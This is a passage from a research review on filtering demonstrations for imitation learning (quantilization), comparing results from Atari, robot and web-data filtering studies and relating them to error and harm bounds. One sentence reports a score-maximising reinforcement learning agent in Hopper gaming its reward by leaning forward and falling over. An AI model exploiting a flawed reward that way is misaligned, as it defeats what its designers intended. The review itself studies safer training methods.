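| Game | Human demonstrations | Top 10% | Top 1% | True performance compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 90 | 9 | somewhat worse |
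| Hopper | 3,835 | 384 | 38 | much better at 1%, little different at larger fractions |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 38 | 4 | somewhat worse |

In all three games, the filtered imitators performed better than a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the score. In Hopper, for example, the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. But plain imitation also avoids such tricks, and filtering clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper at p = 1%. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too favourable.

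In Hopper, the scorer picked out better episodes despite measuring the wrong thing, because human players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better.

Video Pinball was the only game with a selection guarantee, because the hidden part of performance there can only be a penalty. The guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement over plain imitation, so it is consistent with the disappointing result.

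### What went wrong in Mountain Car and Video Pinball?

The cause could be either of the errors Carey warns about, from sampling D or from approximating Q_p, or it could be a misleading scorer. He used one dataset per game and didn't vary its size, so the experiment can't show which it was.

In Mountain Car, stricter filters raised the imitators' scores, so the imitators had learned at least part of what set the kept episodes apart. Their lower true performance therefore seems more likely to come from a flawed scorer than from estimation error. In Video Pinball, the imitators' scores showed no clear trend, even though stricter filters kept higher-scoring games. This suggests that the imitator failed to learn from so few games.

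But the number of games can't be the whole explanation. The Video Pinball imitator had 38 demonstrations at p = 10%, as many as the successful Hopper imitator had at 1%. However, it had to learn from screen images with a deep network, while the Hopper imitator used small networks with two layers of 20 units.

The successful Hopper imitator was also not strictly a quantilizer. The players' keys pushed each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The imitator predicted probabilities for these three options and applied the average push weighted by those probabilities, such as 0.4. No player could have made that move, so it has zero probability under D and the cap of 1/p on the ratio doesn't hold.

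### Changing the amount of data and the fraction separately

An experimenter could separate estimation error from the effects of selection by keeping p fixed while collecting more demonstrations, or by keeping n fixed while making p smaller. Two studies come close to this, though neither uses human demonstrations.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared their method with cloning only the best episodes, which they called percentile behaviour cloning. In one of their tasks, Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in the first of three rooms and then reach the door in the last. The recorded episodes came from an agent that moved at random, and the filter kept only the successful ones.

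Random movement succeeds in 3.1% of episodes, so the filter would have kept about 31 of 1,000 episodes and about 310 of 10,000. The imitator succeeded 69.9% of the time with the smaller dataset and 95.1% with the larger one. The extra data barely helped plain cloning, which succeeded 1.4% of the time with the smaller dataset and 1.6% with the larger one.

Every kept episode is a success, so a perfect copy of Q_p would always succeed, provided that luck outside the agent's control plays no part. In that case, all the imitator's failures come from imitation error. Its failure rate fell from 30.1% to 4.9%, a factor of about six, when the kept set grew tenfold. An error that shrinks as 1/√n would have fallen by a factor of 3.2, and one that shrinks as 1/n by a factor of 10. Two dataset sizes are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with the theory. It also shows that 31 demonstrations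 can bring a large improvement when the rejected ones are nearly useless.

Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, did roughly the opposite. They built datasets from recordings of reinforcement learning agents controlling simulated robots at different stages of training. Four of these datasets contained the same 100,000 expert steps (a step is one action in one situation), but the total rose from 1.5 million steps to 6.95 million, so the expert share fell from 6.7% to 1.4%.

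Their filter keeps a recorded action if a learned estimate of its value is higher than that of the actions the current policy would choose. The table gives returns out of a possible 1,000.

| Expert share | Walker, plain | Walker, filtered | Reacher, plain | Reacher, filtered | Quadruped, plain | Quadruped, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 112 | 461 | 19 | 944 | 125 | 471 |
| 4.9% | 87 | 586 | 20 | 954 | 101 | 455 |
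| 2.2% | 62 | 672 | 15 | 952 | 107 | 482 |
| 1.4% | 69 | 502 | 17 | 947 | 99 | 540 |

Filtered cloning didn't get steadily worse as the expert share fell, as we would expect if the imitator's error depends on the number of good examples rather than their share of the dataset. But the 100,000 expert steps are only a rough estimate of n, because the filter can also keep good actions by poor agents. When Grigsby and Qi kept only the recordings of their two weakest groups of agents, filtered cloning still scored 936 on Reacher. A filter that ranked whole episodes would have had much less good data to choose from.

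If the filter runs during training, a small expert share also means that each update depends on very few examples. At a share of 1.4%, a random batch of 512 steps contains only about seven expert steps. Grigsby and Qi changed the sampling to favour actions that had recently passed the filter, which raised the Walker result at that share from 502 to 828. The same change lowered the average Reacher score on their cleanest dataset from 451 to 137, though the results there varied widely between seeds. Discarding the rejected demonstrations before training avoids the problem of small expert batches, because every batch then comes from the kept set.

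The kind of bad data matters as well as the amount. In a simplified version of Mountain Car, the ordinary filter worked with nine random actions for every expert action, but failed when the nine were deliberately bad and turned the car back just as it was making progress up the hill. Grigsby and Qi attribute this to the scorer, which learns from the same data and overrates actions that appear very often in similar situations. Changing the sampling fixed this case too.

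### Simulated robots and Atari games

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared several fractions of the same data, ranking episodes by return and cloning the top 10%, 25%, 40% or 100% of the recorded steps. The "medium" datasets from D4RL each contain a million steps by one moderately good agent. The "medium-replay" datasets contain everything an agent did in training up to that level, between 25,000 and 400,000 steps. The Atari datasets each contain 500,000 steps from the training of a game-playing agent.

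The robot columns below show average scores over four tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert agent's score. For the Atari games, 100 is a professional human player's score.

| Kept fraction p | Robots, medium-replay | Robots, medium | Breakout | Qbert | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.7 | 59.7 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 45.9 | 59.5 | 73.5 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
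| 40% | 37.5 | 61.4 | 108.2 | 11.8 | 72.7 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 18.6 | 60.7 | 138.9 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 2.1 |

The strictest filter was best on D4RL's medium-replay data, made almost no difference on its medium data, and was much worse than no filter in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the amount of data, which they describe as plentiful in D4RL and scarce in Atari.

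The number of steps alone doesn't support this explanation. The top 10% of an Atari dataset is 50,000 steps, while the top 10% of a medium-replay dataset is between 2,500 and 40,000, so filtering helped where fewer steps remained. A better explanation is that learning to play from screen images takes far more steps than learning to control a simple robot from its joint positions. The error in the general bound depends on L/(pN), and L is presumably much larger for Atari.

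A single agent produced each medium robot dataset, so the best episodes are not much better than the rest and filtering helps little. The medium-replay datasets include poor episodes from early in training, and discarding them helps a lot.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same contrast with small networks and five random seeds. Cloning the top 10% raised the average score from 14.6 to 69.4 on three medium-replay datasets, but only from 53.9 to 60.8 on three medium ones. On the medium Hopper dataset, the score fell from 64.4 to 61.1, well within the variation between seeds.

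Omori and colleagues also tested datasets that mix a medium agent's recordings with an expert's, where the average rose from 47.7 to 104.6. Since about half of the steps in these datasets come from the expert, a filter at p = 50% might have done just as well. They tried only 10%, so their results don't show which fraction is best.

Chen, Lu and colleagues point out that the only way to choose the best fraction of demonstrations to imitate is to run the trained policies in the environment, so they don't consider percentile cloning a realistic method. The support company would have to try several imitators on customers, including some that might perform badly.

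### When every cut-off gives a mediocre imitator

Sometimes imitation works poorly whatever fraction of the demonstrations is kept. In *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) recorded all of the episodes, about 2,000, that an agent produced while learning to control a simulated walking figure. The episodes ranged from very bad to very good. They cloned the top 10%, the top 25%, the top 50% and the full set, and all four imitators were mediocre. They call this the quantity-quality dilemma, because a strict filter leaves too little data and a loose one leaves too much bad behaviour.

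The strictest of these filters still left about 200 episodes, more than six times as many as the smaller Key-to-Door test used. Whether that is enough depends partly on what the imitator can already do. In another experiment, Liu, Zhao and colleagues cloned a fully trained Hopper agent from between 1 and 1,024 of its episodes. An imitator that started with random weights needed many episodes. One that started from a copy of the agent saved two thirds of the way through its training did well with any number of episodes, even one.

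Their method, COIL, is based on this result. At each stage, the imitator trains on recorded episodes close to what it would already do, meaning it gives a reasonable probability to at least 95% of the actions in them. A second filter discards episodes with low returns and becomes stricter as the imitator improves. Training stops when no suitable episodes remain.

| Complete training history | Average of the recorded episodes | Plain cloning | COIL | Fully trained agent |
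|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 975 | 1,480 | 2,873 | 3,163 |
| Walker | 2,685 | 2,100 | 4,391 | 4,866 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,122 | 6,126 | 9,329 | 9,739 |

COIL got close to the fully trained agent in all three tasks. Plain cloning varied so much between seeds that its standard deviation for Walker was as large as its average. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried tightening the filter during training, starting with all episodes and repeatedly discarding the worst 20%. This was less reliable than COIL and usually didn't reach the best recorded behaviour stably.

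These datasets suit COIL unusually well because an agent's training history contains many small steps from bad play to good. Human demonstrations may lack these intermediate steps. For example, the best support agents may do something quite different from average ones, with nobody in between for the imitator to copy.

The same paper casts doubt on one of the largest gains from percentile cloning. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, Chen, Lu and colleagues report a score of 4.3 with all the data and 40.8 with the top 10%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues got about 35 from plain cloning on the same scale, and they quote about 39 from D4RL. The papers may have used different versions of the dataset, but a weak baseline could explain most of the HalfCheetah gain. With a baseline of 35, the medium-replay average for plain cloning would rise from 18.6 to about 26, still only about half of the 53.7 with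 the top 10%.

### Selecting demonstrations for robot arms

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* reports a test on a physical robot arm. The demonstrations came from hand-written control programs that did the tasks about as well as a human operator. Cloning the top 90% gave slightly lower scores than cloning everything in all four tasks:

| Task | Top 90%: episodes kept | Top 90%: score | All data: score |
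|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 900 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Sliding a lid | 657 | 0.659 | 0.681 |
| Lifting a lid | 554 | 0.784 | 0.823 |
| Picking up a lid and placing it | 548 | 0.789 | 0.818 |

If the filter made no real difference, all four results would favour the full data by chance one time in sixteen. We would also expect a difference this small from the theory, since discarding a tenth of the data raises the 1/√n limit on error by only about 5%.

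The paper also reports results for stricter filters on the last task. The policy scored 0.789 when trained on the top 70% of episodes (426) and 0.723 when trained on the top 50% (304). Scores varied a lot between trials, and the gap between 0.723 and 0.818 is only about 1.4 standard errors if each filtered policy had 12 trials, the usual number in the study.

The imitator trained on the full set scored 0.06 below the average of its demonstrations, which was 0.875. The imitator trained on the top half scored at least 0.21 below the average of its demonstrations, all of which scored above about 0.935. Halving the data should multiply the limit on error by only 1.4, but the shortfall more than tripled. This may be mostly noise, or the best episodes may have started from easier positions, leaving the imitator with too few examples of the difficult ones. A separate test in the same study shows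 that missing positions can matter. When the researchers removed all sliding episodes that began in the centre of the table, the cloned policy's score from there fell from 0.791 to 0.764.

Filtering has a much larger effect when many of the recorded episodes are failures. Omori and colleagues used simulated robot arms and data from reinforcement learning agents at various stages of training, and compared imitating all the episodes with imitating only the successful ones. For lifting a cube, keeping only the 244 successful episodes out of 1,500 raised the success rate from 46% to 94%. For moving a can, keeping 716 of 3,900 raised it from 45% to 84%. These are the best success rates reached during training, so they overstate how well both methods perform.

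The datasets also came in versions recorded by people, but Omori and colleagues left those out because an earlier comparison had found that plain cloning already did well on them. Their gains therefore come from data chosen for its low quality, and we should not expect gains of this size from human demonstrations.

Human operators discard most of their failed demonstrations, so researchers often can't rank the rest by success alone. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start from demonstrations that all succeeded and look for the ones a robot can't copy reliably. For example, a person can easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot that copies this grip often drops it.

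Demo-SCORE first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several points during training. Ten runs at each point, fewer than a hundred in total, can be enough. A small classifier learns to predict from the robot's position whether a run will succeed, and it has to predict well on runs from a different point in training. The method then keeps the demonstrations whose average predicted success is above the average for the runs, and trains a new policy on those. The new policy's success rate was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on all the demonstrations.

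Demo-SCORE doesn't set p in advance, because it keeps however many demonstrations pass the threshold. The tests used deliberate mixtures of better and worse strategies, so the gain on an ordinary dataset may be smaller. The scorer is still a significant improvement on one that rates only the person's performance, because it can reject excellent demonstrations that the imitator would copy badly. But if the first policy fails mainly from difficult starting positions, the classifier may learn to associate those positions with failure and discard the demonstrations that show how to handle them.

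*CUPID* also scores demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the robot's performance would change if a demonstration had more or less weight in training.

### Results by number kept

The table below puts the results in order of the number of demonstrations kept, with episodes first and then single steps.

| Task | Who made the data | Kept fraction p | Number kept n | Filtered, compared with all data |
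|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | people | 1% | 4 | somewhat worse |
| Mountain Car | people | 1% | 9 | somewhat worse |
| Key-to-Door, small dataset | random agent | about 3% | about 31 | 69.9% against 1.4% |
| Hopper | people | 1% | 38 | much better |
| Walker, complete training history | learning agent | 10% | about 200 | mediocre in both cases |
| Lifting a cube | learning agents | 16% | 244 | 94% against 46% |
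| Picking and placing a lid | control programs | 50% | 304 | 0.72 against 0.82 |
| Key-to-Door, large dataset | random agent | about 3% | about 310 | 95.1% against 1.6% |
| Moving a can | learning agents | 18% | 716 | 84% against 45% |
| Reaching a position | control programs | 90% | 900 | 0.90 against 0.92 |
| Robots, medium-replay | learning agents | 10% | 2,500–40,000 steps | 53.7 against 18.6 |
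| Breakout | learning agent | 10% | 50,000 steps | 28.5 against 138.9 |
| Robots, medium | partly trained agents | 10% | 100,000 steps | 59.7 against 60.7 |

Neither n nor p predicts whether filtering helped. It helped with about 31 episodes in Key-to-Door but not with 304 on the physical robot. Of the four tests at p = 10%, one showed a large gain, one a large loss, and two little change.

The quality of the rejected data is a better predictor of how much filtering helps. The largest gains came where most of the rejected episodes were failures or came from barely trained agents, and there was little or no gain where one competent agent or program had produced all the data. Breakout is an exception, since its data came from an agent in training and filtering still did badly. Task difficulty probably matters there, because an imitator that learns from images needs many more examples.

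There is little evidence from human demonstrations. Only Carey's experiments on three games used them, and two of the sets he kept at 1% were smaller than any other in the table. None of the experiments varied N and p separately with human data, so we can't tell how many human demonstrations a given filter needs.

The table also provides very little evidence about safety. Except in Carey's games, the experimenters ranked the demonstrations and judged the imitators by the same reward, so they would not have noticed a flaw in it. Those results show when filtering raises a score, but they can't show whether an imitator's harm stays below μ/p.

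## What studies of web-data filtering found about quality and quantity

Experiments on filtered imitation use small datasets and test only a few kept fractions. Developers of language and image models also choose how much data to keep, but from far larger datasets. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they use text or images from the web and usually discard most of what they collected. Researchers have compared filters that keep anywhere from 2% of a web crawl to all of it, on models whose sizes differ by a factor of several hundred.

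These studies also vary compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which the bounds on imitation error leave out. A developer with little compute can't train on the whole web even once. Discarding the worse part then does no harm, because training would not have reached it. Data becomes scarce only when the developer has enough compute to go over the kept part many times.

### How a strict filter loses its lead

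In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) called this problem the quality-quantity tradeoff. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept about 10% of the pairs, those whose captions best fit their images according to an existing model.

After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5% ahead in average accuracy over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training had gone over each filtered pair about 35 times, but each pair in the full pool only three or four times.

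To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues start from a standard formula for the error y after training on n samples:

y = a·n^b + d.

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, a is a scaling constant, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The fitted value of b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the pairs ranked between the top 30% and the top 40%. Doubling the fresh data would cut the error above d by about 12% with the better pairs and 7% with the worse ones.

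They then assume that b shrinks towards zero with a half-life τ as the data repeats, so that after k earlier passes it is

b·(1/2)^(k/τ).

If τ were four passes, for example, the best pairs would have a b of −0.09 on their fifth pass, and each would then improve the model less than a fresh pair from the worse group. The fitted curves show a similar result, with the best tenth falling behind the worse group after its fourth pass.

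The best cut-off therefore becomes less strict as training gets longer. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, Goyal and colleagues estimate that it is best to use the top 10% of the pool when training on up to 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% after that. They derived these estimates from separate fits to each tenth of the pool, and the models they trained on combined tenths performed close to these estimates.

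The exact figures probably don't apply to text or demonstrations. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons and keeps repeated data useful for longer. Goyal and colleagues warn that the unfiltered data might take much longer to overtake the filtered data if the pool were ten times larger.

### What a repeated example is worth

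For text, the best-known estimate of the effect of repeating data comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on limited amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts held-out text. In one comparison, a model trained four times over on 44 billion tokens (words or parts of words) had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

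Their formula converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, then

fresh equivalent = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where R* is about 15.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent in fresh data, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

No number of repeats is worth more than 16 times the original data. (Long runs can be worse than the formula predicts, because the loss sometimes starts rising partway through training.)

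Suppose a developer has enough compute for one pass over the full dataset. With p = 10%, the same compute allows ten passes over the kept set, which are as useful as 78% as much fresh text of the same quality. With p = 1%, it allows a hundred passes, which are as useful as only 16% as much fresh text. Repetition therefore makes up for most of the lost quantity at p = 10% but very little of it at p = 1%.

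But repetition doesn't reduce the estimation error bounded by 2L/n, because that bound already assumes that training finds the policy that best fits the kept set, however many passes this takes. Repeats help a language model because one pass leaves much of the data unlearned, but they add no information about how a support model should handle a request that no kept conversation contains.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared repeating data with filtering it less strictly. Training for almost two passes on the quarter of the text that another language model predicted best improved results on 19 language tasks. Removing passages that appeared more than once didn't help. They recommend reserving filters for noisy datasets, but they worked mainly with C4, a collection of web text that had already been filtered.

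Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered web dataset, with DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb's documents according to a quality classifier. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over RefinedWeb at several compute budgets, but only after they increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorisation.

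When a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained for ten passes over part of the strict set, doubling the usual weight decay raised its average score on 22 tasks from 0.489 to 0.523. One pass over ten times as much text of the same quality gave 0.550. A test that changed only the filter could therefore have wrongly favoured the looser one.

When data is limited, repeating better documents more often works better than repeating every document equally. When Fang and colleagues had about twice as much text as they needed, a model trained on up to five copies of the best documents and fewer copies of weaker ones scored 41.2 out of 100 on the same tasks, compared with 40.4 when all the selected documents had the same number of copies. When they had far more text than they needed, using one copy of each of the best documents did as well as varying the number of copies by quality.

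Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would train a better model than many passes over the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline.

### When no filter did best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the case that Fang and colleagues left open. They asked which dataset gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute, so they varied model size and training length and took the best result. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without the usual clean-up.

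Common Crawl is too large to go over many times, so five filters were applied to a random sample of about 670 million tokens. This kept the relative sizes of the filtered datasets the same as in their full-sized versions.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
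| English | documents that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | documents that pass all three filters and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents without duplicates and with a high quality score | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of English text. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually had lower loss than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The largest model trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37, and the loss still seemed to be falling as models grew.

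With the smallest model, however, Mohri and colleagues saw no sign that the unfiltered data would ever overtake any of the filtered datasets except DCLM-Baseline, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the sample. The unfiltered sample was also the worst of the six datasets at low compute, so a developer who tested filters only on small, short runs would have reached the opposite conclusion.

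Mohri and colleagues repeated the DCLM-Baseline test with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, because 14 million might be too few to train any of these models properly. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

#### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

The unfiltered data took longer to overtake RefinedWeb when the sample was larger. For the billion-parameter model, it took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion, so a sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered data overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample, but Mohri and colleagues predict that it never would on the largest.

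From these results they estimate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 floating-point operations of training compute. They put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

They reached this figure in two ways, by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the data. The first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 passes over the entire crawl. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both lines fit the measurements closely, but each is based on at most five model sizes, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested.

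Duplicates add to the uncertainty. Mohri and colleagues expect more of them in the full crawl than in a small random sample, though they don't think this would change the general conclusion. Fang and colleagues found that the share of near-duplicates in DCLM-Baseline rose from 33% to 83% when they built the dataset from 20 times as many crawl files.

Mohri and colleagues also note that they tested only one common kind of model, in which every parameter is active for every token, and didn't vary the order or weight of the data. They didn't study later stages of training or crawls that contain a lot of AI-generated text. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

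#### Adding deliberate junk

To find out how much bad data a model can tolerate, they also added junk to the unfiltered sample. One kind was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words. The other was more web documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

The smallest model did worse with either kind of junk. As models grew, the made-up words stopped hurting performance and the shuffled documents began to improve it. After more than about 11 billion tokens of training, the model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with every mixture containing shuffled documents than with the original sample, except the mixture with eight times as much junk. Mohri and colleagues expect that mixture to beat the original sample too with longer training.

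Shuffled documents still contain information, because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. A large model can learn from this while still distinguishing shuffled text from normal text. Mohri and colleagues illustrate why model size matters with a mathematical example in which a simple linear model must learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap. If the model has at least as many independent components as there are tasks, it can fit every task perfectly, and the extra tasks do no harm. If it has fewer, learning one task may make it worse at another.

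Similarly, Muennighoff and colleagues found that they could replace up to half of a model's training text with computer code, a useful but unrelated kind of data, without lowering its average score on language tasks.

### What quality classifiers select

The filters in these studies score quality imperfectly, which could by itself explain some of the failures of strict filtering. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier finding by Leo Gao that aggressive filtering can worsen a language model's performance on a wide range of tasks, because the filter's objective is a poor proxy for quality.

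*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) examined the most common type of scorer. To build one, a developer collects a small set of good documents and trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The documents that score as most similar to the good set become the training data.

The experiments always had enough text to train on without repeats, so a stricter filter did not reduce the amount of training text. For most choices of good set, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, rose as the filter became stricter. With a good set of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy fell when the filter was too strict, probably because the selected text was too specialised. A stricter filter can therefore lower accuracy even when it leaves enough data.

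The models' predictions of the good documents didn't consistently improve as accuracy did. For all but one of the sets of good documents, the loss on those documents fell and then rose as the filter tightened. For two of the sets, the strictest filters led to a higher loss than no filtering.

Nait Saada and colleagues explain this by what an ideal classifier would compute. Its score rises with the ratio

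(probability of the document in the good set) / (probability of the document in the web crawl).

A document can score highly by being typical of the good set or unusual for the web, so the filter favours the part of the good set that least resembles ordinary pages. Accuracy rose because that part happened to be closest to the test questions.

Imitating good text more closely was less effective than filtering with a classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues tried selecting web documents to match the whole good set. Training on these documents led to better predictions of that set but lower accuracy than training on the classifier's selection, except when the good set was the test itself. In another experiment, they used the top 20% of the crawl as a new good set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They also used that 20% as the good set for a new classifier,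 and a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl chosen by this classifier scored 53.8%.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale, not for finding a tiny set of excellent documents. Their June 2026 revision still recommends filtering for that purpose, a month after Mohri and colleagues argued that enough compute makes filtering unnecessary. The two results are compatible because Nait Saada and colleagues tested models with 350 million parameters and never had to repeat data.

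A developer who ranks demonstrations with a classifier of this kind should expect the same bias. Suppose the best support agents confirm the customer's account details in 60% of conversations and other agents do so in 50%. The best agents also use a particular sign-off in 5% of conversations, and the others use it in 0.5%. The sign-off is much stronger evidence of who wrote the reply, so the strictest filters would select conversations for the sign-off and not for confirming account details. The selection guarantee would still hold, but the imitator would copy a habit that has little to do with quality.

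### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues expect some kinds of bad data to harm even a large model. They distinguish text about other topics, which a model can learn separately, from text that gives a wrong answer to the question at hand. If a model reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen, it will learn the wrong capital.

They argue that such text is rare on the web. In a small check, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In every subject, supporting documents were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones.

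Mohri and colleagues' shuffled documents hurt the model only at the very start of a document. Before the first word, a model has no information about whether the text will be shuffled, so its predictions have to allow for both possibilities. After a few words, it can distinguish the two. The harm doesn't come from a lack of capacity, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect a larger model to remove it.

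A bad demonstration is usually a wrong response to a situation that good demonstrations also cover, and nothing in the situation indicates which kind of response to produce. For example, a customer's refund request looks the same whether the recorded agent went on to handle it well or badly. A large imitator trained on all the data will therefore learn to give good and bad replies in the same proportions as the agents did.

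Mohri and colleagues also give a simple model of when filtering helps with wrong answers. Suppose that a trained system responds to a situation by giving each answer as often as it occurred in similar situations in its data. Let g be the share of good answers before filtering, t the share of good answers that the filter keeps, and f the share of bad answers that it keeps. After filtering, the system gives a good answer with probability

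g / (g + (1 − g)·f/t).

This is higher than g whenever f is smaller than t.

For example, suppose agents handle a refund request well 30% of the time, and the filter keeps 20% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones. It keeps 9.5% of the conversations, and the system replies well 63% of the time instead of 30%. Without the filter, more data and a larger model would only bring the system closer to 30%.

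The Key-to-Door experiment fits this pattern, because ten times more data barely helped plain cloning, while discarding the failures helped a lot. The finding that unfiltered data works best therefore doesn't carry over to demonstrations where people often act badly in situations the system will face.

It may still apply to some of the demonstrations that a filter rejects. A conversation may get a low rating because the customer was angry about a late delivery, even though the agent replied well. Other rejected conversations may show how customers describe a problem or what the company's products do, and an imitator can learn this even from a conversation that ended badly. Discarding these conversations loses information without removing many wrong answers. In the formula, if the filter rejects nearly every good answer in some situation, t is close to zero and filtering can make the system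 worse there.

None of these studies measured harm, and average loss is a poor substitute because rare harmful behaviour barely changes it. Mohri and colleagues mention another group's argument that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. But this benefit depends on a later training stage that removes the behaviour, and a model that only imitates its demonstrators has no such stage.

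Keeping all the data also affects safety differently from loss. With no filter, the ceiling on harm is at its lowest, μ, which is a good reason to filter less if μ is acceptable. If the demonstrators often do harm, training on all their behaviour reproduces it, and a model large enough to benefit from unfiltered web text will reproduce it more accurately.

### The best cut-off changes with scale

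The more general finding does carry over to imitation learning, where the best cut-off also depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and the available compute. The direction of each effect is fairly consistent between the web studies and the theory of imitation error.

A stricter filter works better when there is more data to start with. Mohri and colleagues found that RefinedWeb stayed ahead for longer when they started from a larger sample, just as the best p falls as N grows.

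Larger models seem to do better with a looser filter, but for different reasons in the theory and in the web experiments. In the 2L/(pN) bound, a more complicated class of policies has a larger L and so needs more demonstrations. In the web experiments, a larger model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without mixing it up with good text. This second reason applies only where the model can distinguish the two.

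Longer training also favours a looser filter, because repeated examples lose their value. This effect is likely to be strong for demonstrations. If each of the support company's 10,000 conversations has 500 tokens, the whole dataset has 5 million, less than a hundredth of the smallest sample that Mohri and colleagues used. At p = 1%, only 50,000 remain. A developer can afford hundreds of passes over so little text, but by the estimate for language models, passes beyond the first 16 or so add very little. (In practice, the developer would start from a model that has already learned from web text, which reduces how much the demonstrations have to teach.)

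The fraction of demonstrations chosen in small, short trials may therefore be too small for the final system. If the trials also used only a sample of the demonstrations, the fraction may instead be too large. A developer who plans to scale up would do better to test several fractions at two or three sizes, tuning weight decay separately for each, and see whether the best fraction rises or falls with size. Tests on the finished imitator would still have to count harmful behaviour directly.

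## Ways to use more data and still favour the best demonstrations

A developer who keeps only the best 1% of demonstrations (p = 1%) loses whatever the imitator could have learned from the other 99%. Several methods recover some of this information, but not all of them keep the 1/p ceiling on harm.

### Pretraining on everything, then fine-tuning on the best

In the most common method, the developer first trains a model on all the available data, which may include web text as well as all N demonstrations. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on the kept set alone. By then the model has already learned the language and much of the subject, so it mainly has to learn from the kept set which kind of behaviour to produce.

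In an early and influential test, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with mostly human-written responses. They took 400 examples from highly rated questions and answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and wrote another 200 themselves. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. With a smaller model and 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality raised the average grade by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no further improvement.

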